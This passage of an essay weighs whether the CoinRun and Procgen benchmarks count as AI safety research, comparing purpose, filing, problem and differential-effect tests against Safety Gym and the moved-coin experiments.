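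Correlations also don't measure how much the research mattered. The most capable AI systems of the following years were language models, and Procgen seems to have contributed little to them. Meanwhile, safety researchers used it for the moved coin, the maze agent and the experiments on asking for help. Procgen was built as a capabilities benchmark but quite possibly did more for safety, because the capabilities it encouraged turned out not to be very important. How much credit it deserves depends on what would have happened without it. Hubinger had already proposed a suitable maze in 2019, so someone would probably have demonstrated the failure in another game.

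### When reliability also sells

Someone could reject the differential-effect test altogether. Brakes make a car safer and also more useful, because nobody would drive fast without them, but it would be strange to say that brake engineers don't work on safety. Likewise, fixing a medical system trained on too few patients prevents injuries, whether or not the fix also helps its developer sell it.

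The usual reply, that companies will do this work anyway, is plausible for failures that customers notice and the company pays for. It is much less plausible for failures that are rare or that hurt somebody other than the customer. A company could also fix a problem only after several years of accidents, and research that led to an earlier fix would prevent some of them.

However, making a system more reliable can increase total harm if it leads people to use the system more. Suppose a robot does a million tasks a year and causes one accident in every 1,000, or 1,000 accidents a year. Better generalization halves the accident rate, but it also makes the robot good enough for more jobs, so it now does four million tasks a year and causes 2,000 accidents. Whether that is worse depends on what the robot replaced, since people have accidents too.

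The brakes comparison works best when everyone agrees on where the car should go. Advocates of the differential-effect test mostly worry about very capable systems with the wrong goals, and making those systems more reliable doesn't address that worry. People who worry more about ordinary accidents have good reason to count reliability research as safety research.

### Why the tests disagree about CoinRun

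Safety Gym and the moved-coin experiments come out fairly consistently as safety research, which makes them useful for comparison.

| Test | CoinRun and Procgen | Safety Gym | Moved-coin experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No | Yes | Yes |
| Filing | Mostly ignored | Highlighted by the newsletter, missing from the donors' review | In a newsletter title |
| Problem | Only on a broad list | Yes, safe exploration | Yes, distributional shift |
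| Differential effect | Unclear, probably no when released | Probably yes | Probably yes |

The purpose and filing tests mostly agree about CoinRun, but they aren't independent. The review for donors covers the field one organization at a time, and reviewers naturally look first at what safety teams publish. They could easily miss a paper from OpenAI's RL team that didn't mention safety, regardless of its content.

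CoinRun looks most like safety research under the problem test because that test ignores who did the work and what came of it. A researcher who only wants stronger agents can still run into a problem that safety researchers care about, such as overfitting. The problem and purpose tests will therefore conflict whenever a failure is both dangerous and bad for business, not only in the case of CoinRun.

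The differential-effect test is the only one whose result can change long after publication. OpenAI's purpose was fixed by 2019, but the benchmarks' effects depended on how people used them later. Classifying CoinRun by its effects in 2020 would have required guessing that researchers would soon modify the game by moving the coin.
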